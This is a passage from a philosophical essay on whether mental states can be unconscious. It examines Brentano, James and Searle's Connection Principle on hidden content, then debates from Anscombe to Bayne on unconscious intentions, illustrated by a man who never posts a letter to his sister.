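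Brentano also required that when an argument infers an unconscious thought from its effects, those effects be beyond doubt, which ruled out clairvoyance and premonitions. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley had pointed to the discoveries of geniuses, which seem to arrive without any conscious thinking. In a passage that Wakefield quotes, Brentano replied that geniuses are even rarer than sleepwalkers, and that they may have forgotten the conscious steps. He added that if unconscious thinking exists, it should be possible to find it in less unusual people. Freud's everyday examples meet this demand, but they leave open the possibility that the conscious steps were forgotten.

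Suppose that I think of A and then of C, and that B is the natural link between them, but I don't remember thinking of B. James saw no need to assume an unconscious thought of B. Either I thought of B consciously and immediately forgot it, or the brain process that normally accompanies B led from A to C without producing any thought of B.

James treated unrecognised feelings in a similar way. A man may discover that he has been in love for weeks with someone he thought he merely liked. James held that the feeling had been fully conscious all along, that the man had only now named it, and that the more ardent feeling he has after the discovery is a new one. In James's view, an idea exists only while it is conscious, and at other times something else exists in its place. This fits Freud's patient Lucy R. rather well, since she had many conscious feelings about her employer but had declined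 to call them love.

Eric Thomas Weber points out in *James's Critiques of the Freudian Unconscious* that James had already answered many of Freud's 1915 arguments in 1890, and that Freud did not acknowledge the answers. But James's answers work better for some cases than for others. A momentary link between two ideas may well have been conscious and then forgotten, since a thought that lasts half a second is easy to forget. The breast-feeding mother's trouble, however, lasted for days and came back with each child. To explain it the same way, James would have to suppose that she thought "I will fail" at every feed and forgot it every time. The only evidence for these forgotten thoughts would be that the theory requires them, which is the complaint James himself made about the unconscious.

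His other alternative, the brain process, is harder to dismiss, since everyone agrees that something was going on in her brain. But saying that a brain process caused her trouble does not settle whether the process was about anything. James assumed that only a conscious process could be about something, and Searle has tried to prove something close to this.

### Searle's Connection Principle

Searle rejects only those unconscious mental states that could never become conscious. He named this view the Connection Principle in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and argued for it at greater length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The 1992 argument has seven steps, which he did not intend as a strict deduction.

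1. Some states are really about something, while other things only behave *as if* they were. One can say that water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom and looking for the easiest route. If that made the water mental, everything would be mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires are really about something. It is literally true of a man in a dreamless sleep that he believes Denver is the capital of Colorado.
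3. Whatever a state is about, it presents under some aspects and not others. This "aspectual shape" is part of what makes it the state it is.
4. Facts about behaviour or about neurons, described as such, do not amount to facts about aspects.
5. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except the activity and structure of neurons.
6. So an unconscious state has an aspect only in the sense that it is a possible conscious thought.
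7. What exists in the meantime is a feature of the brain that is able to cause a conscious thought with that aspect.

Searle's argument rests mainly on steps 3 to 5, which he illustrates with water. A thirsty visitor to a laboratory wants a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O, because she has never learned that they are the same and thinks H₂O is some kind of solvent. Yet whenever she walks towards water she walks towards H₂O, so her walking is as much a search for one as for the other. Searle argues that we could not settle which she wants by seeing her refuse a flask labelled "H₂O", because this only shows what she does with a label. We would still have to know what she means by it, and other interpretations of her words would fit the same behaviour.

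In his view, examining her brain does not help either. With a perfect science of the brain, we might learn that a certain pattern of firing always accompanies the desire for water and never the desire for H₂O. But we would still be inferring the desire from the firing, using a law that connects the two. The visitor herself does not need to infer it, because while she is consciously thirsty, she thinks of what she wants *as water*.

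But suppose the visitor falls asleep still wanting a drink. According to Searle, nothing is then left of the desire except neurons, and there are no aspects at the level of neurons. He resolves the difficulty by comparing her desire to a bottle of poison on a shelf, which is still poison because it can poison someone, even when it isn't doing so. Similarly, her brain contains something that can produce a thought of water, not a hidden thought of water.

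On Searle's account, a repressed wish can still be about something, since repression only blocks the brain from producing a conscious thought that it would otherwise produce. He denies only the existence of what he calls the "deep unconscious", mental states that are inaccessible to consciousness even in principle. Many psychologists and linguists hold that people see depth or form sentences by following rules they could never become aware of. Searle thinks a brain mechanism produces the useful pattern of behaviour without anyone following a rule, consciously or unconsciously.

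Step 4 seems to be the weakest. Searle is right that a description of firing neurons does not mention aspects, but it does not mention life either, and it does not follow that nothing made of cells is alive. Searle himself holds that the brain causes consciousness, and that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain which we cannot see in any single neuron. If conscious aspects can arise in this way, he needs a reason why unconscious ones cannot. He says that none of the objective levels at which we describe the brain includes aspects, but his opponents deny exactly that.

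The poison example also suggests a different conclusion from the one he draws. Poison can kill because of its chemical structure, which it has even while it sits on the shelf. If the visitor's sleeping brain can produce a thought of water rather than of H₂O, something in the brain's structure presumably accounts for the difference. One could say that the unconscious content consists in this structure.

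### Whether the hidden state exists all along

Freud thought that a repressed wish continues to exist as a wish while it is repressed. In *The Unconscious*, he says that mental processes are "in themselves unconscious" and compares becoming conscious of them to perceiving the outside world with the senses. Searle says this makes unconscious states like furniture in an attic, on which we occasionally shine a torch. He objects that seeing a bicycle is separate from the bicycle, whereas the consciousness of a conscious thought is not separate from the thought. He also suspects a regress, because if the act of perceiving my thought is itself unconscious, it seems I would need to perceive that act too.

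Freud has a fair answer to the worry about a regress. I can see a bicycle without observing myself seeing it, and similarly an inner perception might make my thought conscious without itself being conscious. The other objection is harder for him to answer, but it concerns how a thought becomes conscious, not whether it had content beforehand.

Searle thinks the old dispute between the Freudians and their opponents is empty once we accept his view. He compares it to asking whether a man's back pain continues while he is fast asleep or stops and then returns when it wakes him. We can say either, because we agree about the facts.

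But people who ascribe a hidden wish usually mean that it affects what the person does. In *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente* (2022), Tárik de Athayde Prata argues that Searle cannot account for this. If objective phenomena such as neurons have no aspects, then a state has no aspect while it is unconscious, and its aspect cannot explain anything that happens during that time. The man who keeps missing the train to his brother's supposedly does so because of how he unconsciously thinks of the visit. On Searle's theory, only neurons are at work when he copies down the wrong date. They could have produced a conscious thought of dreading the visit, but no such thought played any part. Searle could answer that the same neurons account for both the mistake and the possible thought, but then it is unclear what the thought adds to the explanation. The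 dispute is therefore about more than words, since Freud and Searle disagree about whether the content of a hidden wish can help explain what the person does while the wish is still hidden.

### What "could become conscious" allows

It is unclear which states the Connection Principle excludes. Searle imagines that everyone who wants water has the same brain pattern, and that scientists then find a group of people who have the pattern and seek out water but cannot become conscious of wanting it. Nothing is wrong with these people, whose brains simply work that way. They seem to have a desire that could never be conscious. Searle answers that the pattern can cause the conscious desire, as it does in the rest of us, and that something must be blocking it in these people.

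Critics have used this answer against Searle. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" and none in "singer", and linguists explain this by a rule that the speakers are unaware of using. If other people used the rule consciously, and had the same brain pattern as we do when they used it, then by Searle's reasoning our use of the rule would only be blocked from consciousness, not deeply unconscious. The same reasoning would allow almost any unconscious rule that a psychologist might propose. Searle could insist that the conscious people must actually exist, but then what my brain state is about would depend on other people's minds.

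Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raise a related problem in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, to which Searle replied in 1994. They ask what has to be able to become conscious. If it is enough that somebody could consciously have a thought with the same content, the principle excludes nothing of interest, since linguists consciously think about hidden grammatical rules. So Searle must mean that the particular state now in the person's brain could have been conscious.

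That claim does exclude something, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that it is true. A state is a belief rather than a doubt partly because of what it causes the person to do. Making a state conscious usually changes what it causes, so it might also change what kind of state it is. If so, the original state could not have been conscious. Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this position correctly guess the word's first letter and number of syllables more often than chance. On a standard explanation, the brain's representation of the word is active, but not active enough to become conscious. Once it is active enough, the person can say the word, and quite different laws apply to the representation. Remembering the word may therefore not be the same event as not quite remembering it, with only consciousness added. Similarly, they say, a shout and a whisper can have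 the same content, but a particular shout probably could not have been a whisper.

Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection, and it does not show that content and consciousness are unconnected. Searle can also avoid it. He denies that the same thing persists and is conscious at some times but not at others, and he requires only a brain state that can cause the right conscious thought. But then he has to say which ways of causing that thought count.

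Freud observed that when an analyst tells a patient about an idea the patient has repressed, little changes at first, and the patient usually rejects the idea again. The patient now has the idea both as a memory of what the analyst said and as an unconscious trace of the original experience. Freud remarks that hearing something and living through it are quite different, even if the content is the same. So a patient who thinks "I hated my father" on the analyst's word has a conscious thought with the right content, but the old hatred may still be unconscious. Similarly, a student who reads about a grammatical rule in a textbook can have a conscious thought of the rule.

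The principle therefore either admits too many states or needs an account of the right way for a state to become conscious, which nobody seems to have supplied. Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle never explains why content should require consciousness. He says only that he can think of nothing else that would distinguish real aboutness from the as-if kind, and they object that this gives no reason to pick consciousness over, for example, relative humidity.

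### Content from experience and content from function

A road sign is about a bend only because people use it that way, so its aboutness is derived from theirs. Aboutness that does not derive from anything else is called original. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, all original aboutness comes from conscious experience. When I look at a lemon, for example, my experience presents something yellow and roughly oval without anyone having to interpret it. Uriah Kriegel examined Searle's argument and others like it, and concluded only that the idea that aboutness depends on consciousness deserves more serious attention than it has had. He thinks some versions of this idea are compatible with a scientific account of aboutness.

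Defenders of this theory still have to account for unconscious states. Kriegel has proposed that such a state has a given content if an ideal interpreter, who knew all the relevant facts, would ascribe that content to it. The original aboutness comes from the interpreter's conscious thoughts. The man's dread is then about his brother because an ideal interpreter would take it to be. This proposal allows more states to have content than Searle's principle does, since it does not require that the man could ever become aware of his dread. But what a hypothetical interpreter would think can hardly help to make the man miss a train, so Prata's complaint about Searle seems to apply here as well. And if Searle is right that facts about behaviour and brains leave aspects open, the ideal interpreter would have no basis for choosing between them.

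Angela Mendelovici holds that original aboutness is a feature of experience, so unconscious states have none of their own. Some may still derive their content from the person's disposition to accept that this is what they mean. That might work for my belief that my street runs downhill, which I would endorse if asked, but it works badly for a repressed wish, because the person is disposed to disown it.

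Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan instead start with causes and functions. Many things carry information about others, as smoke does about fire. Dretske argued that an inner state comes to represent something when it acquires the function of indicating it. Suppose that a rat learns to run to a tray when it hears a tone. The tone produces a state in the rat's brain, and learning gives that state control over the rat's legs because it indicates the tone. If a similar noise later triggers the same state, the state fails to perform its function and misrepresents the noise as the tone.

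Millikan looks instead at what uses a signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, and the habit has survived because there sometimes is. The slap therefore means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. In her theory, a desire's function is to help bring about what is desired, however often it fails. Awareness is not part of either theory. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* uses Millikan's theory to defend mental processes that could never become conscious.

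The table gives what each view implies about the two cases that matter most.

| View | A repressed wish | A state that could never become conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Freud, as Wakefield reads him | About something, even while repressed | Can be about something, if it represents |
| Brentano and James | No such mental state; perhaps a forgotten conscious one, or a brain process | Not mental |
| Searle | About something, because the brain could produce the conscious wish if nothing blocked it | About nothing; a brain mechanism, perhaps a useful one |
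| Kriegel | About whatever an ideal interpreter would say | The same |
| Mendelovici | About nothing, unless the person is disposed to accept a content for it | About nothing originally |
| Dretske and Millikan | About something, if it has the right function | The same |

Theories of function accommodate hidden states most easily, but they have difficulty explaining how a state represents something under one aspect rather than another. Creatures that sought water and creatures that sought H₂O would have drunk from the same ponds, so natural selection could not have favoured one search over the other. A defender can answer that the difference lies in how the brain represents the liquid. The laboratory visitor's two representations may pick out the same liquid but have different parts and effects. One is connected with taps and glasses, and the other, if she has it at all, with chemistry and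 warning labels. Searle will ask what gives those parts their meanings. If the answer is again their functions, more than one meaning may still fit. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether a frog's visual state when it snaps at a fly is about a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, although they agree about the frog's behaviour and history.

A patient may want a man gone as his father, as his mother's husband or as the owner of the family firm, and the difference matters a great deal to psychoanalysts such as Freud. Unlike "water" and "H₂O", these descriptions can stop applying to the same thing. The mother might remarry, or the father might sell the firm. If the patient's hostility then moves to the new husband, or disappears with the sale, that is evidence of how he had been thinking of his father, even if he was unaware of it. Searle would say that such evidence cannot *constitute*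 the aspect under which the patient thought of him. But the pattern would be hard to explain without supposing that something in the patient distinguished the father from the owner before the sale.

There is a reasonable case that a state can be about something without its bearer's knowledge, at least where its content would be evident in how the person's behavior changes with circumstances. The case is stronger for the mother's fear of failing than for very specific interpretations of it, such as that she feared failing *as her own mother had*. Freud went further when he listed decisions, which commit a person to acting, among the things that can be unconscious.

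## Whether one can act on an intention one does not know one has

Even if a hidden state can be about something, it might only ever be a fear or a wish, and neither commits a person to doing anything. Suppose a man has written to tell his sister that he is selling their late mother's house, and he dreads her answer. He has carried the letter in his coat for three weeks. He walks past a postbox twice a day, and every evening he is annoyed to find that he has forgotten to post it. He says he means to post it, and he is sincere. His dread might explain all of this. But a friend suspects that the man also intends to keep the letter back, and that he acts on this intention whenever he passes the postbox, without knowing that he has it.

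Many philosophers would say that people cannot act on an intention they do not know they have, because people who do something intentionally must know what they are doing. This idea comes mainly from Anscombe. Hamlyn (1971), in *Unconscious Intentions*, reports this reasoning but defends unconscious intentions with ordinary examples that do not depend on Freud. Gustafson (1973), in *On Unconscious Intentions*, contrasts this defence with Frederick Siegler's 1967 argument that the Freudian idea is incoherent. Steele (1974), in *Unconscious intentions*, examines three then-recent writings on the subject and argues, more speculatively, that there are no good reasons to believe in such intentions.

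### Anscombe's question

Anscombe tests whether an action is intentional by asking whether the question "Why?" applies to it. She starts with cases in which the question does not apply, because it would be circular to define it as asking for a reason for acting. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, sorts these cases into three kinds. A man may not know that he is doing the thing, as when he is sawing and has not noticed the noise he is making. He may know of it only by observation, as he knows of the movements of his gut. Or he may know without observation that he moved, but not what made him move, as when his body jerks while he is falling asleep.

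Someone who jumps back when a crocodile leaps at him knows at once what made him jump, but what he knows is a cause and not a reason. Someone who says he acted "for no particular reason" still accepts the question of why he did it, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money he has in his pocket. Anscombe says the same of "I don't know why I did it".

This matters for Freud, because many neurotic patients know what they are doing but cannot say why. A woman who checks the gas tap for the fifth time knows that she is checking it, so she checks it intentionally, even if she does not understand her motive. The man with the letter, by contrast, does not know that he is keeping it back. If the friend asked why he was doing so, he would deny that he was.

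People's knowledge of their own intentional actions normally does not come from observation. Someone watching a man tap his foot cannot tell whether he is following the music or signalling in code to the tenant downstairs, but the man can tell without watching his foot. Kneer stresses in *Success and Knowledge in action* that Anscombe thinks the man knows what is actually happening, not merely what he has in mind.

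Anscombe compares our knowledge of our own actions to a shopper's list. The shopper carries his list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list does not match the purchases, the detective has recorded them wrongly, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper has bought the wrong things. Similarly, when what we do does not match what we take ourselves to be doing, the mistake is in what we did.

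Holton doubts that Anscombe has explained "without observation" well. Anscombe says we observe something when a separate sensation tells us about it. But many people think we perceive the position of our limbs through a dedicated sense, and we see things at the edge of our vision without any sensation that we could easily describe. An argument against unconscious intentions needs only the claim that people know what they are doing without having to work it out from their behaviour, not Anscombe's full account.

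### The argument against unconscious intentions

One can turn Anscombe's account into an argument with three premises.

1. To act on an intention to do something is to do that thing intentionally.
2. People who do something intentionally know that they are doing it, without inferring this from their behaviour.
3. People with an unconscious intention do not know in this way that they are doing what they intend.
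4. So nobody acts on an unconscious intention.

The premise about acting on an intention is slightly too strong, because people often act on an intention and fail. Someone who sets out to swim the Channel and turns back has acted on an intention to cross it, but has not crossed it. The premise should say that acting on an intention involves at least *trying* to do what one intends.

The premise about unconscious intentions is true only if "unconscious" means inaccessible, not merely unattended. This narrower sense still covers the intentions that Freud's followers care about.

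The remaining premise, that agents know what they are doing, has some support from ordinary judgement. If a colleague asks me to stop tapping my foot and I had not noticed I was doing it, then I was not doing it on purpose. But nothing in this example suggests a hidden aim, so it is a poor test of whether an aim could be hidden. Suppose instead that I tap my foot only when a rival is giving a talk, and harder when the talk is going well. I still have not noticed, but it is now less obvious that I am not doing it on purpose.

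Someone could insist that the knowledge is part of what "intentional" means. That would resemble defining "mental" as "conscious", which Freud thought irrefutable but unwise to adopt. Anscombe has a better argument, which is that there would be no intentional action if people only ever answered "for no particular reason" when asked why they acted. This may well be true, but it concerns intentional action in general. There would be no promises if nobody ever kept one, yet people break promises every day. Similarly, intentional action might require that people usually know what they are doing, but not that they always do.

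Anscombe also allows that animals have intentions. A cat stalking a bird cannot answer questions about what it is doing, so a creature can have an intention without being able to answer such questions. She could reply that the cat does not sincerely deny that it is stalking the bird, whereas the man with the letter does deny that he is keeping it back.

### The man who makes ten carbon copies

The best-known objection to Anscombe comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagines a man who writes heavily on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. The man does not "know, or believe with any confidence" that he is succeeding (reprinted in Shepherd and Carter 2022). Davidson thinks that if all ten copies are legible, the man is certainly making them intentionally. If Davidson is right, a person can do something intentionally without believing that he is doing it.

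Shepherd and Carter mention several philosophers who answer that the man does not make the ten copies intentionally. This is hard to accept if he did exactly what he set out to do by the means he chose, but easier the more his success depended on luck. Another answer relies on the difference between "is doing" and "has done". A man can be crossing the street even if a bus stops him from reaching the other side, so he can know that he is crossing it before he gets there. Kneer thinks this works for crossing a street but not for every action, because nobody counts as crossing the Channel if they give up after a few strokes.

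Kneer believes that cases like swimming the Channel raise a worse problem than Davidson's. While the swimmer is still in the water, there is no fact yet about whether she will get across, so there seems to be nothing for her to know. His solution is to judge her knowledge afterwards, since once she has arrived we can truly say that she knew she was crossing. In *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?*, Özaltun (2022) also argues that the link between intentional action and knowledge is worth keeping.

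A simpler defence is that the man knows what he is doing under some description. Davidson accepted this himself. The man knows that he is pressing hard on the paper and that he is trying to make ten copies.

However, this defence does not make an action intentional under every description. The man with the letter also knows what he is doing under some descriptions, such as walking to work and hanging up his coat. If that were enough to make him keep the letter back intentionally, then Anscombe's sawyer would intentionally saw Smith's plank, since he knows that he is sawing a plank. To act intentionally under a description, a person has to know that he is doing what it describes, or at least that he is trying to.

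The man making copies meets this condition, since he is unsure only of the result and can say what he is trying to do. If his friend is right, the man with the letter is trying to do something without knowing it. So Davidson's example counts against the premise that agents always know what they are *doing*, but not against the weaker premise that they know what they are *trying* to do. The weaker premise is enough to rule out the friend's explanation.

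### MacIntyre's condition

*The Unconscious* (Alasdair MacIntyre, 1958) gives a less demanding account of intention. It begins with two models found in the work of the philosopher John Passmore. In the first, an intention is a pattern in a person's conduct that leads up to some satisfying end. In the second, it is a plan in the person's head. A man who eats his dinner while thinking about the stock market has made no plan to eat, but he eats intentionally. If he drinks his neighbour's coffee in the same state of mind, he does so by mistake. This favours the first model. But people also hide their plans or never get to carry them out, so a plan can exist without a matching pattern of conduct.

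MacIntyre concluded that an intention has two parts, a pattern in the person's behaviour and the possibility that they will avow it. If salt dissolves in water, he argued, it makes no sense to say that it only seems soluble. But a person may behave ambitiously without being ambitious, so at some point we have to ask them. If they admit their ambition, we have all the evidence we could have. If they deny it, they owe us some other explanation of their behaviour.

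A neurotic patient may be unable to admit an intention for years. MacIntyre's condition is therefore hypothetical. He says an intention "must be capable of being avowed", which requires only that the patient *would* avow it if not for the disorder. The man with the letter could meet this condition now while sincerely denying that he has the intention.

MacIntyre applied the condition to one of Freud's patients, a woman of nineteen who could not go to bed until she had performed a long ritual. She removed the clocks, the jugs and anything else that might fall or make a noise, and then inspected the room. After putting out the light, she had to turn it on again to inspect the room once more. An ordinary observer would say that the ritual unfortunately kept her awake. On MacIntyre's reading of Freud, she performed it *in order* not to sleep, because she was unconsciously afraid of what might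 happen if she did.

The condition is attractive because it explains why analysts care so much about what their patients eventually say. But it is difficult to apply, because MacIntyre says only that the circumstances in which the patient would avow the intention depend on the disorder and its causes. If a patient never avows it, the analyst can always reply that the treatment did not go far enough. MacIntyre also suggests that if Smith denied his ambition with special vehemence, we should perhaps treat the denial as almost as conclusive as an admission. Both admission and vehement denial would then count as evidence of the ambition, although someone without it might also deny it vehemently.

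A sincere avowal can be false. When MacIntyre discusses memories that patients recover in treatment, he points out that George IV "remembered" commanding troops at Waterloo, although he was not there. A patient can be similarly mistaken about an intention, especially after an analyst has suggested it for months. MacIntyre distinguishes sincerity from truth when he discusses memories, but not when he discusses avowals.

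Another possible objection to the condition is that what someone would later say seems to be evidence of an intention, rather than part of what an intention is. Suppose the man with the letter dies before anyone can ask him about it. If he did intend to keep it back, that was presumably because of what was going on in him as he passed the postbox, not because of what he would have told an analyst two years later.

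Levy (1980), in *Philosophical Criticisms of the Unconscious in Psychoanalysis*, complained instead that critics such as MacIntyre treated the unconscious as a way of explaining what people do unwittingly. He thought the real justification for the idea was resistance, in which patients fight off their own thoughts and wishes. In a preface to the 2004 edition, MacIntyre largely agreed that he had neglected resistance. His new examples include a man whose evident anger makes other people wary. When friends mention it, he denies being angry and then becomes openly irritated with them. MacIntyre infers that the man has two unconscious desires, one to attack somebody and one not to recognise that desire.

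Resistance gives an observer some evidence before the patient admits anything. But it does not show what the patient is resisting, and people also become irritated by suggestions that are wrong. Even if the angry man's desires are as MacIntyre describes them, they are motives rather than intentions.

In the same preface, MacIntyre returns to the young woman's ritual and moves too quickly from motive to intention. He says that her unconscious fear gives her reasons to put off sleep, and that to say she has these reasons is to say that she intends what she does. But people have reasons for many things they never set out to do, and a frightened person can lie awake all night while trying to sleep.

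### What acknowledgement adds

De la Puente (2021), in *The Unconscious, Drive, and Desire in Anglo-Saxon Philosophy and Psychoanalysis*, groups MacIntyre with the philosopher David Finkelstein. Unlike Davidson, who located unconscious attitudes in a separate region of the mind, both think of them as attitudes that influence a person's behaviour but that the person cannot put into words. However, patients can often put such an attitude into words because their analyst has told them they have it, and this does not seem to be enough to make it conscious.

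Richard Moran describes a woman whose analyst convinces her that she feels betrayed by someone. She accepts the evidence and can report the feeling. But when she considers whether that person really betrayed her, she finds that the answer is no, or that she cannot tell. Normally, people answer questions about their own attitudes by considering what those attitudes are about. If someone asks whether I think it will rain, I look at the sky. Moran calls this transparency. The woman cannot find out what she feels about the other person by thinking about that person, and has to rely on evidence about herself.

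Moran adds that better evidence would not solve her problem. Even if she could read her own mind by a kind of telepathy, and so knew instantly and infallibly what she felt, she would still be unable to speak *for* the feeling, and learning that it was groundless would give her no way to change it.

The point is even clearer for intentions. When I ask myself what I intend to do this evening, I normally answer by deciding what to do. "I'm going to bed at midnight" expresses a decision, whereas "I'll be up until two, judging by last week" is a forecast. The man with the letter might come to believe his friend and say, "Apparently I'm keeping it back," yet still conclude, whenever he thought about whether to send it, that he should and would. Once he can say, "I'm not sending it," his friend can ask him why, and he can reconsider. MacIntyre similarly says that patients can redirect their intentions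 only after acknowledging the purpose of what they have been doing.

Finkelstein counts a belief as conscious if the person can express it simply by ascribing it to themselves. A patient who merely repeats her analyst's opinion about what she believes does not express the belief in this way. Lee (2004), in *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief*, finds this test inadequate and proposes that a belief is conscious if the person has ascribed it to themselves without relying on evidence about their behaviour. A drawback of Lee's test is that someone who has never said or thought that they believe their street runs downhill would hold that belief unconsciously, even though they could state it at any moment.

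Moran's and Finkelstein's accounts also differ on a woman who says, "I know he did nothing wrong, but I'm furious with him." She passes a test like Finkelstein's because she expresses her anger, but she lacks the endorsement that Moran requires. For anger, Finkelstein's result seems right, since people are often consciously angry for no good reason. For intentions, Moran's account fits better, because someone who says "I intend to keep this letter back" and means it has decided to do so.

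This creates a further difficulty for MacIntyre. If avowing an intention involves making up one's mind, then the man who finally says "I'm not sending it" may be deciding this for the first time. His avowal would then be genuine, but it would not show what he intended during the previous three weeks.

### Intention as whatever settles and guides conduct

Some philosophers, such as Alfred Mele, define an intention by what it does. On this view, an intention settles how to act, so that the person stops weighing the alternatives. It then starts the action at a suitable time and guides it to the end. Mele gives the example of unlocking his office door in the morning, which he does intentionally but so habitually that he never decides to do it.

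If an intention is whatever plays this part, the definition doesn't require the person to know about it. Paul (2009), in *How We Know What We're Doing*, supports separating intention from knowledge, arguing that intentions are practical attitudes, not beliefs, and need not involve a belief that one will do what one intends. The knowledge that Anscombe describes would then normally accompany an intention but might occasionally be missing.

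Mele's door case differs from Freud's cases, however, because Mele could immediately say what he was doing if asked. The example shows that people can act on an intention without thinking about it, which Anscombe could accept. To show that people can act on an intention they do not know they have, a defender of the causal view needs a case in which a state settles and guides what a person does but the person cannot report it.

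In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) names Mele as an opponent and denies that anything inaccessible to a person could guide that person's conduct in the right way. His topic is volition, the state that starts and guides an action as it happens, whereas an intention can be formed weeks earlier. He discusses patients with anarchic hand syndrome, which follows certain kinds of brain damage. Some patients complain that one hand has a mind of its own. It may lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink, or grab the steering wheel while the patient is driving.

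When a patient has an anarchic hand, something in the brain represents a goal and guides the hand towards it. But Bayne denies that this is a volition, because the sight of a cup or a steering wheel triggers it and the patient's own beliefs and intentions do not affect it. He contrasts the patient with someone who reaches for a doughnut in spite of a diet. The dieter will leave the doughnut alone if he hears that it is poisonous, or that he can have a million dollars for not taking it. As far as Bayne knows, neither would affect an anarchic hand.

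He concludes that a volition must be able to contribute to the central coordination of what the agent believes, wants and intends, and he argues that only conscious states can do this. His main support is that things we perceive unconsciously can speed up or slow down our thinking, but we have to become conscious of them before we can use them in deciding what to do. This is a claim about how human minds work, so experiments could overturn it.

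The argument also does not apply directly to the man with the letter, whose volitions may all be conscious. He knows that he is walking to work and that he is hanging up his coat. A hidden intention might work entirely through ordinary actions like these. But it would still have to influence which of them he performed, in a way that depended on what he knew and what else he had planned. Otherwise it would be more like whatever moves the anarchic hand than like an intention.

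The causal view allows hidden intentions, but the more completely a hidden state functions as an intention, the harder it is to see how the person could fail to notice it. I can easily overlook a habit that makes me take the old road home, but I would be much less likely to miss a settled plan that took account of my diary, my wife's questions and the times of the post. A hidden plan of this kind is still possible on the causal view, but anyone who claims to have found one has to explain why the person doesn't notice it.

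### Wishes that produce symptoms without a plan

James Hopkins and Sebastian Gardner argue that many of the symptoms Freud described do not involve such plans. They start from wish-fulfilment, which Freud illustrated with a dream he often had after eating salty food. He would grow thirsty in his sleep and dream of drinking cool water. His thirst caused the dream, and the dream eased the thirst for a while. But the dream did not arise from a belief that dreaming would get him a drink.

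Intentional action has a different structure from wish-fulfilment. If I am thirsty while I am awake, my desire combines with a belief that there is water in the kitchen, and I go there because I expect that to satisfy the desire. In wish-fulfilment, the desire leads directly to a representation of its own satisfaction, without a belief about means. Hopkins and Gardner think that an unconscious wish can produce a symptom in the same way. The wish motivates the symptom, and what the wish is about explains the form the symptom takes, but the person does not intend the symptom.

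In Freud's account of the young woman's ritual, the large pillow at the head of her bed was not allowed to touch the wooden bedstead. One day she realised that the pillow had always been a woman to her and the upright bedstead a man. Freud concluded that she wanted to keep her parents apart and was doing so "by magic". If she unconsciously believed in this magic, then moving the pillow was an ordinary attempt to achieve a goal, and only her belief was strange. Hopkins and Gardner do not need to attribute this belief to her, because on their view an arrangement of the bed that represented her parents as apart was enough to soothe her.

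As part of the ritual, she also insisted that the door between her bedroom and her parents' bedroom stay half open. An open door does discourage a couple from making love, and according to Freud she had pretended to be frightened as a child in order to keep it open. If Freud was right about what she wanted, keeping the door open is a much better candidate for an unconscious intention than what she did with the pillow, because it was an effective means and she had used it deliberately before.

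MacIntyre says that to call something wish-fulfilment is to find a purpose in it, such as a gratification it secures or a pain it avoids. But a dream can secure a gratification that nobody was aiming at. Hopkins and Gardner, who separate wish-fulfilment from purpose, can explain why the content of a symptom matters without supposing that anyone planned the symptom. This is an advantage over both MacIntyre and a purely mechanical account. On their account, though, an ingenious interpreter can find a representation of some fulfilled wish in almost anything. It also does not obviously fit Freud's nursing mother, whose symptoms brought about what she feared.

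### The letter again

On Anscombe's view, the man is not intentionally keeping the letter back, because he does not know that he is doing so. He intends to post it and keeps failing to do so. But his own word does not settle whether he has even that intention. Holton quotes her remark that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider when we ask about his intentions, and this man has walked past a postbox more than thirty times. After three weeks, one might doubt that he intends to post the letter. It would not follow that he intends *not* to post it, since a person may have neither intention.

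MacIntyre would compare the man with the letter to a man in one of MacIntyre's examples, who tells his friends that he is going to end an unhappy love affair but keeps sending the woman gifts. MacIntyre says that if this man is sincere, he has two conflicting intentions and may be unaware of one of them. Whether the same is true of the man with the letter depends on what he would eventually say. He might say, "I was never going to send it." Or he might say, "I was so frightened of what she'd write back that I couldn't think about it," which acknowledges a fear but no intention. His answer could depend a lot on who asked him and how.

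On the causal view, the question is whether anything in the man with the letter has settled the matter. Forgetting shows very little by itself. Bayne describes a father who, preoccupied with work, leaves his sleeping son in a hot car, where the boy dies. We need not suppose that the father wanted this. Stronger evidence of an intention would be if the man with the letter had started to make plans that depended on his sister not knowing, such as inviting her to spend Christmas in the house as usual. People plan around what they intend to do, and someone who merely kept forgetting would have no reason to plan around her not knowing.

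On the wish-fulfilment account, the letter in his pocket may represent a world in which he has not yet hurt his sister. This would explain why he keeps carrying it, even though the sale is going ahead whether he posts it or not. He does not have to believe that keeping the letter will save the house. But keeping it does postpone his sister's anger, just as the open door did keep the young woman's parents apart. If he wants to postpone her anger, he has an effective means of doing so, and whether he has a wish or an intention depends on whether he is using that means *because* it works.

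Anscombe's arguments do not establish that people must always know what they are trying to do, so the friend could be right. But three weeks of forgetting are not much evidence for his claim. He would have a stronger case if he offered to post the letter on his way to the station, and the man thanked him, said it needed a different stamp, and put it back in his coat.

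## Whether a hidden intention belongs to the person, to a part or to a mechanism

Suppose the friend is right, and something in the man with the letter is set on keeping it back. Leavy would say that this intention must be the man's own, because there is nobody else it could belong to. But there are at least two other possibilities. A part of the man might have aims of its own and conceal them from the rest of him. Or a mechanism might simply turn his attention away from the letter, as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot pan, in which case nobody intends anything.

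"Belongs to" can also mean several things. A man's heartbeat is his because it happens in his body, but he does not do it. His humming is something he does, even if he never notices it and would rather stop. A promise he has thought over and stands by is his in a stronger sense. When Leavy says that unconscious forces "are me", he must mean more than that they occur in me, since my heartbeat also occurs in me and I do not will it.

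### Sartre's argument against the censor

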